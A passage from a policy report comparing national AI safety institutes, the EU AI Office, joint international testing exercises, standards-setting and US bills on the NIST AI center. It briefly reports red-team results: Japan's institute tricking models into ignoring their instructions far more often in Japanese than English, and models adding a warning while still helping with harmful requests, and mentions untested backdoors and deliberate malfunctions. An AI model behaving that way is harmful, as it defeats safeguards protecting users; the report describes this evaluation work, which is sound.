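The standards were not ready in time, so in November 2025 the European Commission proposed the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments that tied the start of the high-risk duties to the readiness of standards and other compliance tools. The Commission presented the amendments as part of a "clear, simple, and innovation-friendly implementation" of the Act and linked them to its own plans for AI growth and adoption. Parliament and the member states reached a deal with the Commission on May 7, 2026, and the amendments took effect in July.

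| Rules | Example | Main enforcer | Enforceable from |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | The model behind a chatbot | AI Office | August 2, 2026 |
| High-risk systems | A program that ranks job applicants | National authorities | December 2, 2027 (previously August 2026) |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | A safety component of a lift | National authorities | August 2, 2028 (previously August 2027) |

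The postponement had a practical justification, since companies can't follow standards that don't exist. But the Commission could have kept the dates and told authorities to be lenient at first, and it chose the option that was easier on business. Tying duties to standards also gives companies that help write the standards an incentive to work slowly, because delay gains them time, although those that want legal certainty have reason to hurry. The Omnibus also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, so it was not purely a concession to industry.

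The Omnibus did not change when enforcement starts for general-purpose models. One likely reason is that the Code of Practice was ready. Under the Act, providers can use the code to show compliance until a harmonised standard for these models exists, so enforcement did not have to wait for the standard. The office and its partners wrote the code in about a year.

### Should one department do both?

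The first argument for keeping enforcement in DG CONNECT is that the same scarce specialists can work on both enforcement and promotion. CFG's *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* calls talent the main bottleneck, and people who understand advanced models can help a start-up in a sandbox as well as question a large developer. A separate agency would need its own managers, lawyers and computers, and might take years to set up. Close contact with business could also help the office write rules that companies can follow. The open letter calling for full enforcement argues that its measures would benefit European companies too.

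The AI Office's conflict of interest also differs from the US center's. The US center tests the products of companies that its own department wants to succeed. Most of the developers that the AI Office scrutinizes most closely are American, so its duty to help European industry gives it less reason to protect them. The Commission has shown that it will penalize large American companies. In July 2026, it fined Google a total of €890 million under another digital law, the Digital Markets Act.

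President Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms. If the AI Office fined OpenAI while supporting OpenAI's European competitors, that accusation would be easier to believe, even if the evidence justified the fine. An independent agency without promotional duties would be harder to accuse of protectionism.

The office may also have reasons to be too gentle. European hospitals, banks and manufacturers use American models, so ordering a model's withdrawal would slow the adoption the office is supposed to encourage. A serious flaw in a model from Mistral, the French developer, would be a harder test, because the EU badly wants a European company to succeed in AI. No such case has become public, and the office's record is too short to show whether it would treat Mistral as strictly as OpenAI.

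Moving the safety unit to another department might change little, because Virkkunen is responsible for both technological sovereignty and the enforcement of the Act, and the Commission as a whole decides on fines. The Act already provides some outside checks, since the scientific panel can raise an alert and a company can go to court. They work better against excessive enforcement than against inaction, because a company can challenge a fine but the panel can't force the office to evaluate a model after an alert. The Commission could strengthen the check on inaction by publishing its reasons whenever the office declines to act on an alert.

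## Institutes in Japan, South Korea, Singapore, China and elsewhere

Japan placed its institute in a computing agency, South Korea in an electronics laboratory and Singapore in a university, all of which already served industry or research. Unlike the EU AI Office, these institutes cannot order a developer to hand over a model. They mostly produce guides, software and question sets that help companies show that their AI systems are trustworthy. There is little public evidence that they test how much a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological or chemical weapon, although Japan plans such tests and South Korea has asked a model some questions about weapons. China divides the work among many existing institutions, including a laboratory that also builds models and has published tests covering all three risks.

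### Japan: twelve ministries and about thirty staff

Japan set up its AI Safety Institute in February 2024, two months after Prime Minister Fumio Kishida asked for one. Its secretariat is in the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a public body that works on computer security and runs national IT exams. The economy ministry and the Digital Agency oversee IPA. According to slides by the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026), twelve ministries and agencies, including the defence ministry and the police, take part in the institute's work, along with five research and technology organizations. The executive director, Akiko Murakami, is also the chief data officer of the insurance group Sompo.

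No law created the Japan AI Safety Institute. Japan's AI promotion law, which took full effect on September 1, 2025, relies mainly on voluntary cooperation by companies and affects the institute only indirectly. The law requires the government to adopt a basic plan for AI, and the first plan, from December 2025, called for doubling the institute's staff of about 30. The law also lets the government investigate harms such as deepfakes, and the institute intends to give technical support, according to its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026).

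Officially, the institute supports the government with research and standards, connects Japanese organizations that work on AI safety, and cooperates with counterparts abroad. In *JAI-Trust*, Murakami (2026) gave it the more ambitious goal of making Japan the easiest country in the world to develop and use AI in. She wants it to spread trustworthy products, make Japanese industry more competitive through international standards, and prevent threats to national security.

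Japan's institute has so far done much more on standards than on national security. Its staff help run the national committee on AI standards and chaired the drafting of two Japanese standards. They are also studying how to certify AI systems that work alongside people, with the stated goal of "formulating a winning scenario for Japan".

### A free testing tool for companies

In September 2025 the Japan AI Safety Institute released its main testing tool, the AI Safety Evaluation Environment, as open-source software. A company uses it to put prepared questions to its own AI system, and an AI model judges the answers. The questions follow the ten criteria listed in the institute's *AI Safety Evaluation Environment Task Force Study Report (FY2025 Edition) Summary* (2026): control of harmful output, misinformation and manipulation, fairness, high-risk or unintended use, privacy, security, explainability,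 robustness, data quality and verifiability. A bank could use the tool to check whether its customer chatbot reveals account details or treats some customers worse than others.

Little of this concerns national security. The criterion on harmful output includes information about terrorism and crime, but it tests safeguards rather than the model's knowledge. The security criterion covers protecting the AI system from attackers, not whether the system could attack others.

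The institute formed a task force of about ten companies, including NTT, NEC, Fujitsu and Microsoft, to suggest improvements. All four sell AI systems or services. The task force warned against both AI that harms people and "safe but inconvenient AI" that users abandon. It wanted evaluation to become an "accelerator" for AI adoption. Experts it interviewed suggested that companies should be able to use evaluation results as evidence that they had taken reasonable care.

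Such evidence would be valuable to a company in court, but its value depends on the quality of the questions. The tool has no agreed pass mark, and the task force still has to work out how to handle AI agents and attacks spread over several messages. Until it does, a company could pass a fairly easy test and present the result as proof that it took care.

Outsiders can read the tool's code and questions, unlike the US center's private benchmarks. But the institute leaves the testing to companies. Its annual report for 2025 lists guides, tools and joint exercises with foreign partners, but no scores of its own for a named model.

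### The Japanese government's view of its own institute

In an April 2026 draft plan for strengthening the institute (*AISI機能強化の方向性（案）*), Japan's Cabinet Office wrote that the institute lacked the researchers and facilities to build its own tools or evaluate models. It relied on partner laboratories and contractors, including NEC, and released their work under its own name. It did not examine models for backdoors, deliberate malfunctions or attempts to steer users' opinions. The Cabinet Office blamed a shortage of staff and money, and concluded that the institute had ended up only writing guides for companies. The economy ministry, METI, had made a similar complaint in January 2026 in *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進*.

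By then the government had begun to spend more on the institute, giving it ¥8.8 billion in the supplementary budget for fiscal 2025, 23 times the ¥380 million of the year before. At the exchange rate in the Cabinet Office's paper, that is about $59 million, almost six times the US center's annual appropriation. But this is a one-off sum, and part of it pays for research on robot safety.

In December 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told ministers to aim for 200 staff at Japan's institute, to match the UK institute. In the same instructions, she called for Japanese foundation models, tax breaks for investment and more than ¥1 trillion for AI programmes. The institute's roadmap sets lower targets of 60 people in fiscal 2026 and 100 by fiscal 2028. The government also planned to lend it 13 officials from other ministries. Five would work on guidelines for particular industries, data quality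 and certification, and three on AI security and national security.

The roadmap includes tests for whether models could help make chemical or biological weapons, and for deepfakes and copyright infringement. The officials also want the institute to check new products for possible misuse if the developer has signed a cooperation agreement. Anthropic signed one in October 2025, and on the same day Takaichi met its chief executive, Dario Amodei. She thanked him for the company's cooperation on safety and its support for start-ups, and said she hoped Anthropic would invest more in Japan. The institute could therefore test models from a company whose investment its own government is seeking.

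### Who handles cyber and weapons risks in Japan

Other parts of the government have led on the most urgent threats. In May 2026 Japan negotiated for access to Anthropic's Mythos, and the prime minister told Hisashi Matsumoto, the minister in charge of cybersecurity, to prepare countermeasures, according to Japan Today's *Japan seeks access to Anthropic AI amid cyberattack concerns*. Later that month, Finance Minister Satsuki Katayama said US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told her of plans to give the Japanese government and companies access within two weeks (Jiji Press' *Japan Seen Obtaining Access to Mythos AI Model Soon*). Neither report mentions the institute. Japan wanted the model mainly to strengthen its defences, so a security ministry or a bank regulator was a natural choice to handle it.

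The government proposed a clearer role for the institute that summer. It released a draft revision of the basic plan on June 19 and hoped for cabinet approval in July, according to Computer Weekly's *Japan revises AI strategy amid frontier AI threats* (2026). *人工知能基本計画（案）* (2026), a version of that draft from Japan's Cabinet Office, calls for the institute to evaluate AI models' cybersecurity capabilities. It names the National Police Agency as the lead for AI-assisted crime and terrorism, including chemical and biological attacks. The police or the defence ministry might therefore run secret tests for weapons risks, but there is no public sign that either does.

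The institute will have to compete for cyber experts with offices that use AI for defence. National Cyber Director Yoichi Iida called it "inevitable" that Japan would use advanced AI against cyberattacks (Latif, 2026, *Japan mulls over utilizing cutting-edge AI systems to counter cyberattacks*). In November Japan announced a $63 million cybersecurity package that includes an AI-powered team to test for vulnerabilities (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Japan Unveils Cybersecurity Package to Combat AI-Assisted Attacks*). Using AI to find holes in computer systems is different from measuring how much an AI model could help an attacker, but both jobs need people who know how to break into computers.

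### South Korea: testing under the AI Basic Act

South Korea opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2024 within the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a state-funded laboratory that develops technology for Korean industry. The institute started with eight people from ETRI and planned to have 18 by January 2025 and eventually about 30, according to Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*. Kim, the institute's first director, said at the time that it was "not a regulatory agency" and would make sure Korean AI companies faced no obstacles to expanding abroad.

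This promise makes sense because South Korea depends on exports. A Korean company that wants to sell a medical chatbot in Europe must meet European rules, and an institute that knows how to test for compliance can save the company time and money.

Parliament passed the AI Basic Act a month after the institute opened, so the Act called for an institute that already existed, as Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* points out. The Act took effect on January 22, 2026, and combines industrial promotion with duties on safety and transparency, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. In the Ministry of Science and ICT's version (2026), Article 12 covers the institute, whose purpose is to protect people's lives, bodies and property from AI risks. Article 11 provides for a separate AI Policy Center, which Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026)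 describes as responsible for developing the country's AI industry. South Korea thus formally separates testing from promotion, though the science ministry is responsible for both bodies.

The Act also requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce risks. The government applies this duty to models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations. A common estimate of the operations needed for training is

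C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of the threshold. The duty therefore covers very few models, and the ministry has also promised companies a year's grace before it imposes fines.

*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the American technology think tank ITIF, criticizes this approach, arguing that computing power predicts risk poorly. It proposes amending Article 12 so that the institute could test systems already in use, monitor failures and publish its findings. It also proposes replacing much of the paperwork for high-impact AI with performance requirements. But testing after release comes too late for an open-weight model with a dangerous ability.

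The institute has helped produce at least one public evaluation. In December 2025 the science ministry announced results for Kanana Essence 1.5, a language model from the Korean company Kakao. The institute and the Telecommunications Technology Association, which writes standards and certifies products, tested the model together. One set of questions covered 35 kinds of risk, including violent and discriminatory language. The institute supplied another set on misuse in areas such as weapons and security. The ministry reported that the model was safer than similar-sized ones from Meta and Mistral.

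The questions on weapons bring the evaluation closer to national security testing than Japan's tool, but the ministry reported only how safely the model answered, not what it could do. The foreign models, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 0.3, were also more than a year old by then, so the comparison was better publicity for Kakao than evidence about the best models available. These limits don't make the result wrong, but the ministry had a duty to promote Korean AI and so had an obvious reason to announce it.

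South Korea has other organizations that could run secret tests of AI models. The National Security Research Institute, a cybersecurity laboratory affiliated with ETRI, would be a natural choice to test cyber capabilities, and the Agency for Defense Development could test chemical and biological ones. If either runs such tests, it has not said so publicly.

### Singapore: a university institute and a market for testing

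On May 22, 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which both regulates and promotes the digital economy, designated an existing research centre, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, as the country's AI safety institute (Digital Trust Centre, 2024, *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute*). The institute has no dedicated AI law behind it. It shares a S$50 million grant with the rest of the centre, and public figures don't show how many people work on AI safety alone.

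The Digital Trust Centre already had a promotional mission. On its website, it says it aims to help industry digitalize, train specialists and "grow Singapore's trust technology industry", meaning companies that sell tools for privacy, security and reliable AI. The Singapore AI Safety Institute is to lead the country's work on AI evaluation and testing in partnership with IMDA. Its initial areas of interest were testing and evaluation, safe model design, content assurance, and governance and policy. The list does not explicitly include cyber, biological or chemical capabilities, though the institute has taken part in joint tests with foreign partners.

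IMDA's testing tools are better known than the institute. IMDA's *About Trust Technologies* presents one of them, AI Verify, alongside the institute. AI Verify is a testing framework and software toolkit that companies run on their own computers. The original version has technical tests for fairness, explainability and robustness, and a checklist of management practices covering eleven principles such as transparency and human oversight. A lender could use it to check whether its software rejects equally qualified men and women at different rates. Companies receive a report they can show to customers. AI Verify has no overall pass mark, and IMDA does not guarantee that a tested system is safe. In 2024, Singapore added Project Moonshot, a separate toolkit for language models.

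The government then tried to create a market for outside testers. In 2025 it ran a pilot that matched companies using generative AI with specialist testing firms, then set up a permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. If a hospital used a language model to summarize patient records, for example, a tester would compare the summaries with the originals, count invented or missing facts, and ask doctors which errors matter. This reveals much more about that hospital's risks than a general test of the model would, but almost nothing about whether the model could help someone make a toxin.

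In 2026 Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, listed an accreditation programme for third-party AI testers among the country's initiatives, according to Indiplomacy. Singapore's conflict of interest differs from the American one because the government wants the country's testing firms to grow, so it gains when more companies pay for tests. A testing firm that depends on its clients may be reluctant to fail them, but accreditation gives the government some control over that.

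Singapore's security agencies are better placed than the institute to test whether AI models can help with weapons development or serious cyberattacks. The Cyber Security Agency protects critical computer systems, and DSO National Laboratories, the main defence research organization, has chemical and biological expertise. Neither is known to have published capability evaluations of leading models.

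### China: a network, a content test and a laboratory

China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association in February 2025, around the time of the Paris AI summit. It brings together existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry. No statute gives the association powers, and at its launch it announced no staff or budget of its own. Its main role has been to represent Chinese experts abroad, while its members do the testing. Several of those members also build AI or promote the industry.

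The most consequential Chinese test is a domestic one that checks the content of chatbots' answers. Companies that offer chatbots to the public in China must run it before they register with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. The method comes from a 2024 document by National Technical Committee 260, which writes China's cybersecurity standards. Testers draw at least 1,000 questions from a larger bank covering 31 risks, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The chatbot must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of 300 or more questions that it should not answer. It may refuse no more than 5% of a similar sample of harmless questions, a limit meant to stop companies from making a chatbot that refuses everything. China turned the document into a national standard that took effect in November 2025.

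These thresholds are clearer than anything in the Japanese or Singaporean tools, but a small sample can still give a misleading result. A chatbot that would refuse 93% of all forbidden questions has roughly a one-in-ten chance of reaching 95% on a sample of 300. The greater limitation for security is that the questions don't test how well the underlying model can attack a network. The first group of risks they cover concerns "socialist core values", including threats to state power and national unity, and others concern discrimination, trade secrets and personal rights.

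In the revised *AI Safety Governance Framework* of September 2025, the same committee also warned that AI could make it easier to obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The framework is guidance and contains no test results.

In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the Shanghai AI Laboratory reported tests of Chinese and foreign models for cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, manipulation and loss of control. The researchers used yellow lines as early warnings and red lines for risks they considered intolerable. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks. For biological and chemical risks, the researchers could not rule out that most of the models had crossed the yellow line. Newer models have replaced those of 2025, so the results are of little use for judging present dangers.

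This work is closer to the UK institute's than anything the Japanese or Singaporean institutes have published. But the laboratory also develops its own Intern models with state support, which gives it a conflict of interest when it judges which models are dangerous. Outsiders can partly check its results for bias by repeating its tests on open-weight models.

China may also test models in secret. The China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, which researchers have linked to the Ministry of State Security, already looks for flaws in software and hardware. It would be a likely place for cyber evaluations, and military medical institutes could run biological ones. Foreign governments have no reliable way to learn what such tests find.

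### Why governments choose industry and research agencies

A government can set up an institute fastest inside an existing agency, which already has a payroll, computers and researchers, so it need not wait for a law. South Korea could therefore open an institute before its AI Act passed, and Singapore could appoint one in a day. Companies also know these agencies as partners already.

Japan's institute describes the drawbacks of this arrangement in its annual report. Rules on civil servants' pay make it hard to recruit AI specialists, and the institute says its many layers of governance make it slow. It also calls itself a "virtual organization" whose members follow different rules for handling information. These differences matter most for tests with secret data. In the April plan, officials wanted to use Japan's security clearance system to protect such information.

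Still, being housed in a civilian agency only partly explains why these institutes do so little security testing. The US center and the UK institute also started in civilian agencies, but both test for cyber and biological risks. They have better access to unreleased models and work more closely with security agencies. The defence ministry and the police were members of Japan's institute from early on, but by the government's own account the institute did not do national security analysis. Their membership evidently did not make up for a lack of staff who could run the tests.

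Japanese officials hope to combine several approaches. They described the British and American bodies as building the government's own ability to test, the EU as relying on law and market rules, and Singapore, Canada and South Korea as using open-source tools and research communities. Japan wants benchmarks that companies help write, government staff who can run their own tests, and technical advice for regulation when necessary. With 100 people by fiscal 2028, it will have to choose which of these to do well. Weapons tests may be neglected, because companies will ask for industry guidelines every week and nobody outside government will notice if a test is a year late.

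### Canada, Australia, India and France

Canada and Australia also put their institutes in their industry departments. If they test in secret, their signals intelligence agencies, the Communications Security Establishment and the Australian Signals Directorate, would most likely do the cyber work. France's combination of security and business is unusually explicit. Its defence and security secretariat and the government's enterprise directorate jointly run the national institute, INESIA, whose members include the national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI.

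| Country | Body and host | Main duties | Cyber, biological or chemical tests published on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute (2024), industry department | Fund and carry out research on AI risks, partly through the research organization CIFAR | None known |
| Australia | AI Safety Institute (announced in 2025), industry department | Test and monitor new AI systems, advise ministers and regulators | None known |
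| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute (2025), a network of universities and other partners under the IT ministry | Develop tools suited to India, for example against bias and deepfakes | None known |
| France | INESIA (2025), defence and security secretariat with the enterprise directorate | Coordinate state laboratories, study national security risks, support regulation | None known |

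## The international network and the contest over standards

Many of the bodies described so far belong to an international network that tries to make their tests comparable. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India are not members. The network depends on cooperation, but the US center has orders to help ensure American dominance of international AI standards.

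### From Seoul to San Diego

On May 21, 2024, at a summit in Seoul, ten countries and the EU signed the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). They agreed to support AI safety institutes and said they intended to share resources and data and to develop international standards, according to Digital Policy Alert. Germany and Italy signed but are not members of the network that followed, which includes Kenya, a non-signatory.

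The members launched the network in San Francisco that November with a mission statement and more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content (Jackson, 2024, *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety*). Neither the statement of intent nor the mission statement is a treaty. Members do not have to test any particular model, adopt a common method or publish their findings, and the network has no power over AI developers.

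In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. DSIT's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change of focus to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Britain and the United States had already dropped "safety" from the names of their institutes. The new name describes the network's work better, since its joint exercises had compared test methods, not judged whether any model was safe to release.

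After the San Diego meeting, the network published eight points of agreement, which UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out. Members agreed that evaluators should state a test's purpose, describe the test well enough for others to repeat it, and estimate the uncertainty. They did not agree on how much to reveal about tests of dangerous abilities. In July 2026 they met again in Seoul and completed their first guidance document, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It is mainly for independent testers and covers choosing benchmarks, getting the best performance out of a model and keeping records, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

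### Three joint exercises

The network has published results from three joint exercises. All the models that members named in them are now old, so the lessons about method matter more than the scores.

| Exercise | Who ran the models | Models | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | US, UK, Singapore | Llama-3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension, questions in 14 languages |
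| Second, February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, Australia (languages); UK (cyber) | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Harmful requests in ten languages, hacking tasks |
| Third, July 2025 | Singapore, France, South Korea (fraud and data leaks); UK, EU, Australia (cyber) | Not named | Tasks for AI agents in nine languages, hacking tasks |

The pilot provides the clearest case for a shared method. Three institutes gave the same model the same school mathematics problems after showing it eight worked examples, but their results differed. Singapore measured an accuracy of 89.9%, the UK 94.8% and the United States 96.4%, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

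The three teams shared their code and read the model's answers together. They found that they had set different limits on answer length and used different rules for extracting the final number. For example, if a model writes "She has 18 apples left out of 24", a program that takes the last number will record 24 and mark a correct answer wrong. After the teams aligned their settings, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. More than 60% of the model's apparent mistakes in Singapore's first run (6.3 of 10.1 percentage points) had therefore come from the test itself.

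An error of that size can change a ranking. In the US center's comparison of GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.8, the gap was smaller than 6.3 points on two of the five benchmarks shown earlier. If two governments had each tested one of those models, each using its own settings, they could easily have disagreed about which model was better.

The pilot also produced a difference that debugging could not remove. On the reading test, the US team told the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving its instructions, and got a score of 82.7. Singapore and the UK used basic instructions and got 77.5 and 73.3. None of these scores is wrong, but the methods suit different purposes. A government that wants to know what a skilled attacker could get out of a model needs the American approach, while a school choosing a homework tutor may learn more from the simpler ones.

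### What counts as a safe answer

For the second exercise, the members prepared more than 6,000 translated prompts. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) found in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, but that some gaps were much larger. Japan's institute tried to trick the models into ignoring their instructions, and with one model it succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese, compared with 26.3% in English.

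The members had another AI model grade the answers and then checked its grades by hand. The human and automated grades differed on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15% of the Telugu ones. In the most common kind of disagreement, the tested model had given a warning but still helped with the harmful request, and the automated grader had counted the warning as enough.

People also had trouble agreeing on what was harmful. Canada's graders pointed out that T. S. Eliot's poem "The Waste Land" has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016. A chatbot that reproduces the whole poem does not infringe copyright there, but it might in Britain, where the copyright has not expired. A common test needs either a rule for such cases or different answer keys for different countries.

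In the third exercise, Singapore tested two AI agents on 156 tasks in each language. Some tasks asked for help with fraud, while others were harmless but could lead an agent to leak private data. Seah, Zheng and colleagues report in *International Joint Testing Exercise* (2026) that the average pass rates were about 46% for one agent and 23% for the other. They suggest, with caveats, that agents are harder to make safe than chatbots, based on the chatbots' much better results in the second exercise.

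The scoring probably explains part of that gap, because incompetence lowered the agents' scores but sometimes raised the chatbots'. In the third exercise, an agent failed a harmless task if it could not use its tools, even if it leaked nothing. In the second, many Telugu answers counted as harmless because they were irrelevant to the question.

The UK, the EU AI Office and Australia ran the third exercise's cyber tests, with ten attempts at each task. One of the two models solved 57% of the tasks in the easier set on some attempts but not on others, so a single attempt would have been a poor guide to what it could do. The testers also found that going from five attempts to ten added little precision. Extra computing time hardly helped the models, which both stopped making much progress before they had used a million tokens. The UK institute's later tests on simulated networks showed that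 this last finding was soon out of date.

### Taking part without control

Membership does not give every country an equal say in these tests. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, examined each institute's role and found that the institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. They found no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the three exercises.

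Kenya's role grew. It graded Swahili answers in the second exercise and wrote ten fraud tasks for the third, including some on phishing and impersonation. But Singapore ran those tasks and provided the scoring tools. The automated graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. Kenya was well placed to notice the Swahili errors but had little control over the graders. National income can't fully explain Kenya's position, because Canada's was similar. The published record does not show whether either country wanted to run models.

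Adan and colleagues found no later exercise by the whole network, but smaller groups have continued the work. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) followed up on the third exercise by testing whether agents leak data during ordinary use, and the British and American bodies tested Kimi K3 together. Two institutes can agree on a method faster than ten, but the other members then have less influence over it.

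### How a test method becomes an international standard

The network's guidance is only advice. A formal international standard would have to come from a body such as SC 42, the joint AI committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The committee's members are national standards bodies, with one vote per country. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private nonprofit, represents the United States and provides the committee's secretariat. The US center can contribute experts and draft text, but it has no vote.

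Suppose Singapore wants a standard for testing whether an office agent leaks customer data. Its standards body submits a proposal, and the other members vote on whether to start work. Several must also promise to supply experts. These experts draft the standard in a working group and revise it after the national bodies comment.

The draft then goes to a 12-week national vote. It passes if at least two-thirds of the committee's full members that vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against it. If 30 full members vote and nobody else does, eight can block the draft even though the other 22 support it. If members ask for technical changes, a second vote of eight weeks may follow. ISO and IEC then publish the standard.

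ISO projects usually aim to finish in 18 to 36 months. The UK institute estimated that the length of the cyber tasks AI models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. If that continues, the tasks will be about 14 times as long after 18 months and about 200 times as long after three years, so a standard that fixed the tasks or the computing budget would probably be obsolete on publication. It would last longer if it instead required testers to report their settings, attempts and scoring rules, the details that caused the trouble in the joint exercises.

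A national body can also submit an existing standard to the joint committee for a fast-track vote, which skips most of the drafting. This gives an advantage to the country that finishes a usable document first.

### The AI Agent Standards Initiative

The US center started its own work on standards for agents in February 2026. Agents are useful only if they can work with other companies' software and data. Without common standards, NIST warned, developers could face "a fragmented ecosystem and stunted adoption". The center is working with NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, the National Science Foundation and other agencies on three kinds of work:

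- **Formal standards.** The center helps industry develop standards for agents and promotes US leadership in international standards bodies.
- **Open-source protocols.** It supports shared rules, written and maintained by outside developers, that let agents and other software exchange information.
- **Research on security and identity.** An online shop, for instance, needs to know whether an agent ordering a refrigerator really acts for the customer it names.

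The protocols could matter sooner than the formal standards, because companies can adopt a protocol before an ISO committee has done much drafting. Anthropic released its Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect AI models to tools and data, in November 2024, and OpenAI and Google both announced support for it within six months.

NIST asked for comments on agent security by March 9 and on agent identity by April 2. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised institutions to take part early, before the standards influence procurement rules and supervisors' decisions. That advice is sensible for a bank, but taking part requires lawyers and engineers, so organizations that can spare them will have the most influence. Foreign organizations must also work through a process run by a government that wants its own industry to lead.

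### Can one country lead a common measure?

NIST announced the network's consensus in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). It wrote that the center takes part to advance practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that the center would keep advocating for US interests. Other members have interests too, but a test method is useful as a common measure only if countries accept it even when the results go against them.

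The joint exercises show that each choice in designing a test can favour some developers, including which languages to use, how much help to give a model and how to define harm. For example, a country could write a test that used only English, which would make a model with weak Japanese safeguards look better than it is. Other countries may suspect this kind of bias if the country writing the test openly seeks dominance.

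The best reply is that other countries have often found nationally led standards useful, and that a country can lead by doing the work first and letting everyone inspect it. Britain's standard for managing information security became the basis of ISO/IEC 27001, which companies around the world now use. NIST chose its 2001 encryption standard, AES, through an open competition that two Belgians won, and ISO and IEC later adopted it.

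In 2006 NIST published a method for generating random numbers, Dual_EC_DRBG, that the NSA had promoted and ISO had also adopted. Outside cryptographers pointed out the weakness in 2007, but NIST did not withdraw the method until 2014, after documents leaked in 2013 strengthened suspicions that the NSA had built in a backdoor. Publication alone did not protect users. The case is a warning for AI because the US center works closely with the NSA.

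In AI, the evidence so far mostly supports the reply. The network's July guidance builds on the center's draft on benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2. The third joint exercise used the center's version of a set of hacking tasks, although the United States did not take part. The members also relied on Inspect, a British testing tool, and Moonshot, a Singaporean one. All of this work was public and adaptable, so they could use it without accepting anyone's claim to dominance.

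The evidence on the other side is weaker. No member is known to have rejected an American method because of the center's mandate. The United States was absent from the third exercise, which appeared a month after Lutnick announced the mandate, but it has not publicly explained why, and it hosted the network's meeting that December. In September 2026, a White House request interrupted the UK institute's access to some new American models. This is a more serious sign of trouble, because even countries that share a good method can't compare results on a model that only one of them has.

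Agents will be a harder test of American leadership. The network plans to pay them particular attention in its next guidance, and the US center is also working on them, with the explicit aim that the US should lead. Advice on running benchmarks has little direct effect on which products sell, but rules for how agents identify themselves and connect to other software could decide which companies' products work together. Other members therefore have more reason to scrutinize an American draft on agents than they had with the one on benchmarks.

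## Proposals to fund, codify or separate the US center

The US center's tasks, including its order to seek American dominance of AI standards, come from a statement by the commerce secretary. No law establishes the center, so this secretary or the next could change those tasks or close it. In 2026 members of Congress tried to give the center a legal basis, and several wanted to give it much more money. They disagreed about whether it should stay in NIST, and some proposals would give important tests or audits to other organizations.

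### What the proposals would change

The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) came first. Two Republicans and two Democrats introduced it in February, and MeriTalk notes that a Senate committee approved an earlier version in 2024. The bill would keep the center in NIST, with the mission of helping companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI, but the section on the center provides no money. It lists 17 functions, covering both security and promotion, in no order of priority. One is to examine safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, and another is to list high-priority occupations for AI training.

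Its confidentiality clause could prevent the center from telling the NSA which unreleased model had a dangerous ability, although informing the security agencies is one of the center's current tasks. If a company marked material as confidential, only the company and the center could see it, and other agencies would get at most aggregated information with the names removed.

The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the version of the House bill that reached the committee vote, puts more emphasis on testing. The center would stay in NIST, become the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and sign voluntary agreements for classified or unclassified tests of cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The bill would narrow the center's promotional duties to supporting American leadership in AI research, development and evaluation.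 It omits Lutnick's orders to resist foreign regulation and pursue dominance in standards, but does not forbid that work.

The bill would authorize $20 million a year, twice the center's present appropriation. An authorization only sets a limit, and Congress would still have to provide the money in its annual spending laws. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that Representative Jay Obernolte, the bill's Republican sponsor, called the sum "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it. Transformer reported that a House rule kept the bill from exceeding the Appropriations Committee's ceiling of $20 million. Obernolte also withdrew an amendment to lift a cap of 15 on the experts the center could hire outside the normal federal pay rules.

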